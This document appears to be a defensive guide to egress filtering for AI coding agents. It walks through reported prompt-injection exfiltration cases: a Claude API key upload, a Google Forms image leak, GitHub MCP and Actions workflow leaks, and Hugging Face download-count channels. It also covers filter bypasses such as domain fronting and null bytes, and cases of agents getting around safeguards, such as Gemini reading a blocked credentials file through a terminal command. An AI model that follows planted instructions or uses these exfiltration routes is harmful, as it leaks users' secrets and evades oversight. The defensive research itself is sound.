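*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic described the finished design in May. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

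The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. Otherwise, code could use the valid session token to make those servers contact the attacker.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because a request sent from Cowork with an attacker's key looks the same at Anthropic's servers as any other customer's request. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits every function on the host.

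A check inside the virtual machine is more exposed than one outside it, because code that takes full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes a way to gain that control in Cowork sessions on a Mac. The researchers used it to reach the Mac's files and didn't report an attack on the proxy. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, though users can still choose local sessions. Anthropic's account of the token check is about the local virtual machine.

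The evidence of a fix is weaker for Claude's ordinary chat. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report for Oasis Security, showed in March that the upload still worked there without any connected tools. The victim followed a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in, along with instructions she couldn't see. When she sent the message, Claude found an old conversation about her health and uploaded it to the attacker's account.

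Luz first planned to send the conversation to the model as a prompt, using the attacker's key. This failed because Anthropic doesn't show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. The Files API doesn't let account holders download an uploaded file either, but they can ask Claude to read it out. Luz gives the API's limits as 500 MB per file and 100 GB per organisation, far above Rehberger's figure.

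Anthropic fixed the flaw that hid the instructions, and on 18 March Luz wrote that the company was still working on the remaining issues. Oasis Security's later post, *Claudy Day*, mentions working with Anthropic "to close the gap", but this refers to the gap between the instructions a user intended and those Claude received. Its follow-up, *PromptFiction*, describes the same upload working from the Claude Desktop app. *PromptFiction* reports that Anthropic stopped links from submitting prompts without the user's review and dealt with the misleading search advertisements that could deliver such links, but it reports no fix for the upload. Administrators should therefore assume that Claude chat still accepts another account's key until their own test shows otherwise.

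Claude Managed Agents, which runs customers' agents in Anthropic's cloud, may also be exposed. In April 2026, researchers configured an environment to allow only GitHub's API. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports that the session's actual allowlist had six more hosts, including api.anthropic.com and Sentry, an error-reporting service that sells accounts to anyone. The settings Anthropic returned to the customer didn't show the extra hosts. Pluto Security didn't report trying an upload with a second account's key, so it's unclear whether one would work. Anthropic's proxy decrypts this traffic and could check the key.

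### Wildcards for cloud storage

Developers often ask for a wildcard when they need only one storage account. Besides Amazon's, PromptArmor warns against two wildcards for Microsoft Azure, one covering storage accounts and the other virtual machines. The one for virtual machines is especially easy to abuse because an attacker can rent a machine, name it under the permitted domain, and find the company's key in the machine's log after a single GET request.

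PromptArmor advises listing the exact name of the customer's own resource. This works well for Azure storage, where the account name is part of the host name. Amazon's S3 needs more care because it accepts two forms of address. One puts the bucket's name in the host name, while the other puts it in the path and uses a host shared by a whole region. Allowing the shared host also allows traffic to other customers' buckets, even though the entry contains no wildcard.

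An exact entry can also become dangerous if the company deletes the storage account it names, because another customer may be able to claim that name. The expired domain on Salesforce's list was claimed in the same way. The company should therefore remove the allowlist entry before deleting the account.

### Google Forms and the limits of allowing only GET

A filter that permits only GET requests can still let data into an attacker's account, because a server can store the data it receives in a GET request. Google Forms, for example, can store answers sent in the web address, and the form's owner can read them in her account. Anyone with a Google account can create a form.

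PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email app. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included a message from the attacker. The assistant then included an image in its reply, and the image's address submitted content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the leak to a Content Security Policy that permitted images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

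PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports the same problem in OpenAI's Codex when users connected it to their email. Asking Codex to sort the inbox was enough to trigger it. The data left in an image request made when the answer was displayed, so Codex's limit on HTTP methods for cloud commands didn't apply. The limit wouldn't have blocked the request anyway, because browsers load images with GET, which the limit allows.

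Other services on Google's domains besides Google Forms can receive data this way. In 2023, Google's Bard could load images only from hosts under google.com. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone could run a small program on one of those hosts, script.google.com, and have it collect the data in an image address. Google said it had fixed the reported issue. If a host runs its customers' programs, those programs can store the data sent to them in GET requests.

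A GET-only rule would slow the theft of the customer file somewhat. If the form accepts addresses as long as those in the image example, sending the file would take 257 requests instead of one upload. But a command in the container could send them in a few minutes without showing the developer anything.

### Assessing a host before allowing it

Besides its questions about attacker-supplied credentials and attacker-owned locations, PromptArmor suggests asking whether the service gives customers their own addresses that they can monitor, and whether the domain's owner is trustworthy. Luz's failed first attempt suggests a further question, whether the attacker can read the data afterwards. An administrator can combine these into a procedure:

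1. Write down the exact host and what the agent needs to do there. For a wildcard, find out what other names it admits. Include any hosts the vendor adds.
2. Find out who controls each name, and reject names whose owner has no established reputation.
3. Search the service's API manual for operations that store data in the account of whoever holds the credential. Check whether a stranger can obtain a credential.
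4. Look for places that accept data without a credential, such as forms, and check whether a GET request is enough.
5. Work out how an attacker could read the data. He may be able to use request logs or, as with the Files API, put questions to a model.
6. Find the narrowest rule that permits the agent's task, and confirm that the filter can enforce it. If there is no such rule, leave the host off the list.

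Suppose the example company's model vendor is Anthropic. The company's developers also ask it to allowlist docs.google.com, to read design documents, and the wildcard that covers all Azure storage accounts, to download test data from one of them.

| Question | api.anthropic.com | docs.google.com | *.blob.core.windows.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent need? | Calls to the model | A few design documents | Test data from one account |
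| Who controls the names? | Anthropic | Google | Each storage customer controls one |
| Can a stranger's credential store data? | Yes, through the Files API | Yes, in the stranger's Google account | Yes, in the stranger's storage account |
| Can data arrive without an account credential? | No route reported | Yes, through a form | Yes, through an upload link the attacker prepared |
| Is GET enough? | Not for a file upload | Yes | For the key, if the attacker logs requests |
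| How can the attacker read the data? | By asking Claude about the file | In the form's responses | In his storage account or its logs |
| Narrowest useful rule | Model calls with the company's credential | Paths of the required documents | The exact name of the company's account |

Filtering by HTTP method doesn't help with Anthropic's API. Uploads and calls to the model both use POST, so allowing only GET would stop the agent from working.

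The company can avoid a rule for docs.google.com if a developer exports the design documents to the repository, where the agent can read them without contacting Google. If the documents change too often for this, the company can use a path rule, but someone has to check which other addresses on the host the documents need in order to load.

The Azure request is the easiest to approve once the developers replace the wildcard with one exact account name. They also have to check who can read the files in that account. If the agent can write to a public folder, an attacker can download the customer file from the company's own storage.

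### Restricting a host to the company's own account

Removing a host is the most reliable remedy, and it often disrupts less work than expected. The commands that build and test the company's software rarely need to call the model, so a separate allowlist for commands can leave out Anthropic's API. It also helps to keep a list of hosts that are always blocked, so that nobody can allow them by mistake. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, a page for administrators of Claude Science, documents a built-in set of domains that the app always blocks.

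When a host has to stay on the allowlist, the proxy can bind it to one account by rejecting any request that doesn't carry the company's own credential. Anthropic did this for Cowork. To read the credential, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so programs in the container must trust the proxy's certificate. Whoever writes the rule also has to know every way the service accepts a credential. The rule can't protect against exfiltration through Google Forms, which accepts submissions without a credential. Anthropic warns that custom components are often the weakest part of a system and counts its earlier allowlist proxy among them. Its new proxy and any version a customer builds are also custom software and need the same scrutiny.

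The vendor can do part of this work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends that a company's proxy add a header naming the Anthropic organisations its users may access. This requires an Enterprise plan and a proxy that decrypts traffic. The feature's stated purpose is to stop employees from switching to personal accounts, so the example company should test whether it also blocks an API key from an outside account. The header can't protect a sandbox in the vendor's cloud because the sandbox's traffic doesn't pass through the company's proxy.

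Another remedy is to keep the company's credentials out of the sandbox and have an outside proxy add them to requests, as with Claude Code's network secrets. Anthropic recommends this for high-security deployments. If the example company's 40-character key gives access to a web service, the proxy, rather than the container, can hold it. Code in the container then has no key to send out through DNS, an image or an upload. Storing the key in an environment variable would still expose it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud version, any command Claude runs can read the variables a user defines.

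This remedy protects the key but not the customer file, which the agent still has to read. The agent can also still use the key. Pluto Security considers the credential store the strongest security feature of Managed Agents, but points out that an attacker who can't steal a token may still misuse the permissions the agent already has. A key that can only read one project limits that damage more than a key for the whole account.

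A proxy that adds the company's key outside the sandbox also has to replace or reject every credential that comes from the container. If it adds the key only when a request has none, a request with the attacker's key goes through unchanged. Some services make it difficult to replace every key. The *Network requirements* page for CodeRabbit, a code-review service, explains that the service's program by default sends an API key twice, once in the header that opens a connection and again inside the connection, where a proxy that rewrites headers can't replace it. CodeRabbit has a setting that sends the key only in the header.

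The example company can combine these measures. It removes Anthropic's API from the commands' allowlist. The proxy discards any credential in the agent program's requests, inserts the company's own, and permits calls to the model but not file uploads. The company also has to block any feature that makes Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, because a request with the company's own credential could use it too.

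## Code-hosting sites, paste sites and package registries

The example company's proxy can restrict the model vendor's API to the company's own account, which protects the data because outsiders can't read what that account stores. The same rule doesn't make a code host safe, because the company's account can post text there that anyone can read. An attacker doesn't need a credential and only has to get the agent to post publicly.

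A coding agent can hardly work without these hosts. It uses the code host to clone repositories, read bug reports and propose changes. PromptArmor notes that an agent also needs a registry such as npm to install a build's dependencies. But these services are also designed to let people publish.

| Function | Who can read the result | Credential an attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, or a new public repository | Anyone | The agent's or his own |
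| Snippet, which GitHub calls a gist | Anyone who has its address | The agent's or his own |
| Issue, pull request or comment | Anyone, if the repository is public | The agent's or his own |
| Build log or summary | Anyone, if the repository is public | The build job's |
| Published package | Anyone, on a public registry | The agent's or his own |
| Download count | Anyone, where the service publishes it | None needed |

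A single commit or package can contain the whole 1,000,000-byte customer file. PromptArmor warns that an agent that has already obeyed an attacker's first instructions can also get more from the attacker's pages on GitHub.

### Private data in a public pull request

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change repositories through the user's GitHub account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test on an account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, where any GitHub user could file one. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

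Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, his plan to move to South America and his salary. The agent acted within the permissions of its owner's GitHub account. A domain allowlist that included GitHub would have permitted this, as would a proxy that rejects other people's credentials.

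By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that checking these calls carefully would prevent the leak, but that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow". Invariant Labs doesn't consider the problem a bug in GitHub's server, so it doesn't expect GitHub alone to fix it with a patch.

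The simplest remedy is to limit the agent's token to the repositories it needs. Claude could not have taken data from the private repositories if its token couldn't read them. Invariant Labs recommends such limits but finds fixed token permissions too rigid for many agents. It proposes restricting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product enforces. That rule would have stopped the demonstration when Claude moved from the public repository to a private one.

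The rule would help the example company less. It governs calls to the MCP server's tools, but commands in the container can already read the company's key and customer file. An agent could copy either one into a comment without opening a second repository.

### Workflows that publish their own output

Many projects run agents unattended. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a job called a workflow whenever something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. The workflow often has access to an API key for the model and a token for the repository.

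Elad Meged of Novee Security, a firm that builds AI agents for automated penetration testing, attacked such workflows in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the vendors' default configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic sequence, in which a bot reads a bug report, takes shell commands from it, gets them approved and posts their output in the public thread. The approval step passes a command because it looks safe, and the workflow posts the output by default. Meged said that neither decision is wrong alone.

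Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's workflow, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the workflow ran 23 checks on shell commands. The checks treated one option of the version-control program git as harmless text, but git interpreted it as the location of a program to run, so Meged could run any code he chose. An attacker could use this to steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026).

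Anthropic then removed the workflow's access to the shell. Meged extracted secrets again, this time through commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data. His last route used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, explains that Claude Code's page-fetching tool had all of huggingface.co on its built-in list of approved hosts. The tool opened any address there without a permission prompt, even if the operator's list of permitted tools would have forbidden it.

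Hugging Face counts a download when someone fetches certain files from a repository. An attacker could set up repositories, have Claude fetch files from some of them and then read the public counts. The choice of addresses would carry the data, as in the ZombieAgent attack. With one repository for each bit, sending the company's key would take 160 repositories and at most 160 downloads, while sending the customer file would take eight million repositories.

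Limiting an agent to reputable sites therefore doesn't prevent exfiltration if those sites publish usage figures, even when an attacker can't see their traffic. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which OSV scores 6.0 out of 10 for severity, in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code. A workflow behind its own egress proxy would have been safe from this route if the proxy's allowlist left out Hugging Face.

Meged told Help Net Security that each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where to look next: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved." He doesn't accuse Anthropic of careless work, and the company paid him bounties across the rounds. But he argues that paying for one bug at a time lets a vendor consider the matter closed while the underlying weakness remains. The weakness is that one component judges a command safe, and a later component relies on that judgement in a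 setting where it no longer holds. He wants the system to check again when it publishes output or loads a file.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) supports him with separate research on the same workflow, done for the security company GMO Flatt Security. The workflow was supposed to accept requests only from people with write access to the repository, but it also accepted them from any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create.

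An attacker's app could open an issue that led Claude to read the job's secrets and write them into the issue's description. Claude had a tool for updating issues because its task was to sort them. The attacker could then exchange the stolen credentials for a token with write access to the code. One of the vulnerable repositories held the source code for Anthropic's workflow component, so malicious code added there could have spread to every project that used the component. Anthropic fixed the access check four days after the report.

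Anthropic's sample configuration for sorting issues had another flaw, which an attacker could exploit without an app. It let any GitHub user start the workflow, and by default the workflow posted a summary on a public page. An attacker could get Claude to include the repository's token in that summary. Anthropic turned the summary off by default, but a command for viewing issues also accepted a full web address and could send a secret to any server. Anthropic wrapped that command in a script that accepts only an issue number.

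Fixes and new bypasses continued from February to April. Anthropic also removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude starts, and made the workflow ignore issues and comments edited after the job begins. Meanwhile, real attackers used variants of the misconfiguration. RyotaK dates one such attack, on the coding agent Cline's workflow, to 17 February 2026.

Google and OpenAI had different flaws of the kind Meged describes. Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but a command could still read them from the program that had started it. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. In OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues, one run of Codex could leave instructions in a shared file, and a second run with more privileges would then follow them. OpenAI split the runs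 into isolated jobs. Underhill notes that OpenAI changed its own repository, so other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

The weakness is fairly common. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that the security company Aikido found the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies.

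### Paste sites and request loggers

A paste site stores text that visitors submit and gives it a web address. A request logger gives the visitor an address and records everything that programs send there. Developers use request loggers to check what their software transmits. Request loggers are even more convenient for an attacker than code hosts, because he can create an address in seconds and read the log in his browser.

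Google's code editor Antigravity restricts the browser its agents use to an allowlist, which by default included webhook.site, a site that logs the requests it receives. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user gives the editor's Gemini agent a link to a guide for connecting an Oracle product. The guide contains planted instructions in one-point type, and Gemini follows them. It collects code and Amazon credentials from the user's project, adds them to a webhook.site address and starts a second agent to open that address in the browser. The allowlist permits this, and the attacker finds the credentials in the site's log.

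Gemini had already bypassed another protection. Antigravity's file-reading tool refused to open the credentials file because the user had told git to ignore it, but Gemini read the file with a terminal command instead. PromptArmor had accepted the recommended settings, which let Gemini decide when to ask a person for approval. The attack required the user to have enabled the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to steal data that didn't.

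Antigravity warned new users about data exfiltration, and PromptArmor accuses Google of giving this warning instead of fixing the problem. PromptArmor didn't report the flaw privately because Google had already acknowledged the risk. The accusation seems a little unfair, since Willison pointed out in November 2025 that Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working to fix. But Google could remove one entry from a default allowlist without solving prompt injection.

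Administrators should remove paste sites and request loggers from every default allowlist. Ordinary builds don't need them, and developers can test outgoing messages with a request logger run inside the company's network. However, a list that permits GitHub's gists still, in effect, permits a paste site.

### Publishing a package

An attacker can also have an agent publish a package. PromptArmor describes this risk for npm, where anyone with a free account can publish. The planted text could include a token for the attacker's account, which the agent would use to upload a package containing the customer file. If the container already held a publishing token, the agent could use that instead, because anyone can download a public package, whichever account published it.

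An allowlist can permit downloads and block uploads on some package registries but not others. npm handles downloads and uploads on the same host, so an entry for that host permits both. PyPI has a separate host for uploads, so a list of exact hostnames can leave it out, but a wildcard for pypi.org would include it.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its own models had put a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation.

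### Scripts that run during installation

Downloading a package can be as dangerous as publishing one. Many packages contain a script that the package manager runs during installation. In the example company's container, such a script would have the same access to the key and the customer file as the agent's other commands. Because the script is an ordinary program, the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model, and the model has no opportunity to refuse.

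A repository can look harmless and still lead an agent to run an attacker's code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch a program through DNS and run it. This gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. The example company's proxy looks up only permitted host names, so this program couldn't have reached the container through DNS, but an installation script that arrives inside a package doesn't require such a lookup.

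In August 2025, criminals used installation scripts to attack users of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. They stole the project's publishing token through a flaw in a GitHub Actions workflow and used it to release malicious versions of Nx packages on npm. On each machine that installed one, the installation script searched for access tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found a command-line agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, it ran the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked it to look for files likely to contain secrets.

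The script then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in the victim's account, and uploaded what it had found. Anyone, including the attackers, could find these repositories with GitHub's search. npm removed the malicious versions within hours and GitHub took the repositories down, but by then others had copied many of the secrets. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

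An allowlist containing npm and GitHub would have permitted both the package download and the upload of the secrets. Restricting GitHub access to the victim's own account wouldn't have prevented the upload, since the script used that account. The case is weak evidence about prompt injection, though, because the script was conventional malware that gave the agents direct orders and could have searched for secrets without them.

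### What a download reveals

An agent can try to download a package whose name contains the company's key. The registry returns an error because no such package exists, but its log now contains the key, where the registry's operator can read it. An attacker who only has an account on the registry can't read that log, so this route is much less useful to him than a DNS lookup under his own domain.

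Public download statistics are more useful to the attacker. npm and PyPI both publish them, so he could register many packages and learn from their counts which ones the agent had fetched. Novee demonstrated the method on Hugging Face. It would probably be less reliable on a package registry, where mirrors and security scanners also download new packages, but the attacker could compensate by having the agent download each package many times. As on Hugging Face, he could realistically obtain the key this way but not the customer file.

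### Restrictions and their costs

The table compares the main remedies, assuming that an attacker already controls what the agent does.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only internal mirror with reviewed packages | Publishing to a registry; leaks through download counts | Malicious packages that reviewers miss | Staff time; later updates |
| Blocked publishing | Publishing to a registry | Installation scripts; download counts | Releases need a separate job |
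| No installation scripts | Code that runs during installation | Package code that runs during tests | Some packages fail to install |
| Token for one repository | Access to other private repositories with that token | Posts in public places; the attacker's own token | More tokens to manage |
| Private logs and summaries | Leaks through a workflow's automatic output | Comments and commits | Outside contributors can't see why a build failed |
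| Review before posting | Leaks that the reviewer notices | Leaks that she misses; other routes | Delay and staff time |

A mirror is a server on the company's network that keeps copies of packages. The container downloads from the mirror and no longer needs access to the public registries. The mirror has to refuse uploads, or at least keep them where outsiders can't read them. It should also hold only approved packages. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the public registry when a program requests it, which would still let an agent affect download counts.

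Approving each new dependency takes work. A waiting period of a few days for new versions would have kept out the malicious Nx releases, which npm removed within hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve those early. An agent in a vendor's cloud may not be able to reach a mirror on the company's network.

If a mirror is too much work, the company can block publishing at the proxy by restricting methods or paths. Developers would then release packages through a separate job that doesn't run an agent or read bug reports. Blocking installation scripts is also easy to try, but it gives limited protection because the agent usually runs the package's code soon afterwards when it tests the software. Packages that compile part of their code during installation will need exceptions.

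The Nx script couldn't have published secrets with a token that works for only one repository and can't create new ones. The drawback is that an agent that has to change several repositories together needs either several such tokens or a broader one.

However, limiting a token to certain repositories may not control where the agent can post. RyotaK explains that a GitHub App can open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed the app. An agent that holds such an app's token could therefore put the key in an issue in the attacker's repository. The token limit protects the company's other private code, but the proxy still needs a rule about which repositories the agent may contact.

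When an agent must see credentials, Willison recommends using accounts with strict spending limits and no access to production systems, so that a theft does less damage. This is practical for a test account with a cloud provider but does not protect real customer data.

Keeping logs private is the easiest of these restrictions for a company whose repository is already private. An open-source project loses more by hiding its logs, since volunteers rely on them to correct their own contributions. It could run the agent in a private repository and keep its ordinary test logs public. GitHub hides known secrets in logs only if they appear in their original form, and it can't recognise customer records.

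Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker could read. He was commenting on an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in which a stranger's support ticket led an agent to copy internal data into the ticket. A reviewer would probably recognise a customer list in a comment. A 40-character hexadecimal key is harder to notice because git commit IDs have the same form. The review therefore works better if a program first searches the comment for the company's actual key.

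An agent that only sorts issues doesn't need to write comments. If it can only choose one of eight labels, it can leak at most three bits per issue, so leaking the 160-bit key would take at least 54 issues. The maintainers might well notice so many strange reports. Some of them would miss the agent's explanations, though.

For the example company, the most important change is to separate the agent's workspace from the public bug tracker. The agent receives bug reports from the tracker but can't post there. It proposes changes in a private repository, and the proxy holds a token that works only for that repository. A developer reviews each change before copying it to any public repository. A mirror replaces both registries on the allowlist, and the proxy blocks gists and other repositories on the code host. This adds a step for every bug the agent fixes, and the developer needs to check the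 files in each change as well as its description, because a single added file could contain all the customer data.

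## Building the outbound filter

The example company's rules for the code host, the package mirror and the vendor's API have no effect on traffic that bypasses the proxy. The company therefore has to close every direct route out of the container before it refines the rules.

### One route out

On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network namespace, an isolated set of network connections that the operating system maintains. Anthropic says this namespace has no connection to the user's network. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Docker's agent sandboxes similarly block raw TCP and UDP connections to outside services, so traffic can leave only through Docker's web proxy.

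Programs get the proxy's address from environment variables. Hostile code can ignore these variables and try to connect directly, but the connection fails if the sandbox's only route out is through the proxy.

Some legitimate programs, including most database drivers and plain ssh, also ignore the proxy environment variables, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a host on the allowlist. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, but that removes the network filter from everything the command does. For instance, git's network commands can reach any host if a developer exempts them. The example company can avoid most exemptions by using git over HTTPS, which works through the proxy, and by starting its test database inside the container.

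Sandboxed code can also escape through another program. Anthropic warns that letting the sandbox use Docker's control socket, the file programs use to send Docker commands, effectively gives it access to the whole machine. Similarly, if an administrator turns off Claude Code's file restrictions but keeps the network ones, a command can edit Claude Code's settings and give itself more access the next time it runs.

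All traffic should also go through the same rules. Claude Code's sandbox has one proxy for web traffic and another for the SOCKS5 protocol, and a company can replace either with its own. Anthropic's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic that a replacement handles. Commands can still use both proxies, so a company that replaces only one has to maintain two filters, and an attacker can send data through the weaker one. Until version 2.1.285, any settings file, including one in a repository the developer had just downloaded, could replace the proxies.

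### Refusal by default

A filter should refuse any request that no rule permits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox, which denies network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84% because Claude could work inside it without approval. But Claude Code doesn't always block unlisted hosts. In the mode that bypasses permissions, sandboxed commands can reach hosts outside the list. In auto mode, Claude names the extra hosts that a command needs, and a second model approves or rejects them.

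An administrator can turn off both exceptions with the setting that refuses new hosts automatically. She also has to lock the allowlist, because Claude Code normally merges the lists from different settings files, which lets a developer add a host without touching the administrator's file.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in its database of software flaws, reports that Anthropic's sandbox library did not properly enforce network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. An administrator who wanted to block everything could therefore have left the network open. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox's general release. The researcher Aonan Guan complained that the advisory named only the library, which most Claude Code users had never heard of, so teams relying on the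 setting had no notice that it hadn't worked.

The company can protect itself against this kind of mistake by using a control separate from the allowlist to block all of the container's connections except the one to the proxy. A proxy that crashes or fails to load its rules should then leave the container with no network access.

### What the proxy can read without decrypting

When a program opens an encrypted web connection through a proxy, it names the host and port it wants in a message the proxy can read. The proxy looks up the name, connects to the resulting address and passes encrypted data in both directions. The program normally repeats the host name at the start of the encrypted session, in a field called Server Name Indication, so that a server handling many sites can choose the right certificate. The proxy can usually read this field too. After that, it can measure how much data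 passes and when, but can't read the data.

The encrypted part of the connection includes a second host name, which the server uses to choose the site that responds. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't check that this name matches the one it approved.

In domain fronting, code in the sandbox asks the proxy for a permitted host but puts another host's name in the encrypted request. This works if the same servers handle both sites, which is common on content delivery networks, companies that serve many customers' websites from shared machines. The proxy connects to the permitted host, and the network's server then passes the request to the attacker's site. Anthropic and Docker both refer to this technique in warnings about their own filters. Some content delivery networks refuse requests in which the names differ, so the risk depends on which provider serves each permitted host,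 and that can change without notice.

Some filters let the program choose the IP address and check only the hostname it sends in a readable field. These filters are much easier to fool, because code can send a permitted hostname while connecting directly to the attacker's server, even if that server shares no network with the permitted host. A proxy closes this gap if it looks up the permitted hostname itself and connects to the resulting address. The remaining risk comes from permitted hosts that share servers with the attacker's site.

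### What decryption adds and what it costs

The proxy decrypts the traffic by impersonating the requested site. It presents a company-issued certificate, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. It can then prevent domain fronting by refusing a request whose inner host name differs from the approved one. It can also apply rules to the request's path, method, credential and size.

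The programs in the container have to trust the company's certificate authority, the key and certificate it uses to issue these certificates. Anyone who stole the key could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the authority. The company should therefore keep the key on the proxy and install the authority's certificate only in the container, not on developers' own computers.

Decryption also exposes more data to the company's own staff. The proxy's operators can read source code, access tokens and everything the agent sends to the model, which may include a developer's private remarks. If the proxy logs whole requests, the logs become another copy of the data the company is trying to protect. For most purposes, the proxy needs to log only the sender, host, path, size and decision, after removing any credentials from the address.

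Some tools stop working behind a decrypting proxy because they have their own list of trusted authorities or accept only one particular certificate for their server. Anthropic says that several command-line tools written in Go, including GitHub's and Google Cloud's, may fail to verify certificates in the Mac sandbox. It suggests exempting them from the sandbox or, for users with a decrypting proxy, turning on the enableWeakerNetworkIsolation setting. An exemption is the worse choice here because the tool then runs with the developer's stored credentials and no filter.

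Amazon's services cause another difficulty because the client signs the contents of each request. If a proxy changes the request, for example by replacing a dummy credential with a real one, the signature no longer matches. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign most of these requests, but it refuses streaming uploads and links signed in advance because it can't re-sign them.

The decrypting proxy for Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents also requires a signed token from the sandbox, according to Pluto Security. A vendor can decrypt traffic more easily than a customer can because it builds the container and can install the certificate before any customer code runs.

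A proxy that decrypts requests can search them for secrets such as the company's 40-character key, but it will miss secrets that code has encrypted or rearranged first. It is safer for the proxy to check that each decrypted request is one of the few kinds the agent needs.

### When two programs read a name differently

A filter usually passes a host name to other software, which makes the connection. If the two interpret the name differently, the filter approves one host and the software connects to another. Claude Code's SOCKS proxy had this flaw for about five and a half months.

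An attacker can sometimes bypass an allowlist that uses a wildcard to permit every subdomain of a trusted domain. The attacker's code requests a name that begins with the attacker's host, continues with a null byte (a character that some software treats as the end of a text), and ends with the trusted domain. If the filter compares only the ending with the wildcard, it approves the request. The operating system then stops reading at the null byte and connects to the attacker's host.

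Guan published the flaw and told SecurityWeek that it had existed since the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic confirmed the flaw to SecurityWeek but said its own team had found it first, published the corrected code on 27 March 2026 and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April and says version 2.1.90 fixed it. Administrators can require version 2.1.90 or later, which includes the fix by either account.

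No security advisory appears to cover this flaw. Guan complained that Anthropic had not assigned it a CVE number (the standard identifier for a software flaw) or mentioned it in the release notes. The security firm Adversa AI's profile of the product, *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, gives CVE numbers for ten other flaws but cites only a news report and Guan's demonstration for this one. A company that relies on CVE alerts would not have known to update.

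Adversa AI recommends removing wildcard entries to protect against flaws of this type. Exact entries would have helped here, because the attacker's altered name doesn't equal any permitted name. Adversa AI also recommends a second, decrypting proxy outside the sandbox, which could refuse the attacker's host after the first proxy had misread the name.

Components can also interpret the same rule differently. In Claude Code, a wildcard at the end of a domain in a web-fetching rule works for the page-fetching tool, but the sandbox ignores it. This is harmless because the sandbox only permits less than the administrator expected. If a component ignored part of a blocking rule, however, data would leak.

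Other filters could copy how Anthropic's Claude Code handles ambiguous IPv6 addresses. Some IPv6 entries can be read either as an address alone or as an address followed by a port number. Claude Code blocks every possible reading of such an entry when it appears in a list of blocked hosts. In a list of allowed hosts, it never permits more than the administrator wrote, and may drop the entry.

A company that writes its own proxy should do the following with each name:

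1. Reject the name if it contains anything other than letters, digits, hyphens and dots. Do not try to repair it.
2. Convert it to lower case and remove a final dot, which DNS allows, so that each host has one form.
3. Compare the whole result with an exact entry.
4. Use that same result, not the program's original text, for the lookup and the connection.

A web address can get around path rules if it contains encoded characters or segments that mean "go up one level", because the server may resolve these after the proxy has approved the path. The proxy should refuse such addresses unless the agent needs them. Custom components are often the weakest, so the company should use an established proxy and write as little of its own filtering code as possible.

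### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The filter would matter less if the agent could read little sensitive data. By default, commands in Claude Code's local sandbox can read almost every file on the computer, including files that store credentials. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the administrator has to list them or turn on a setting that blocks reads from personal folders.

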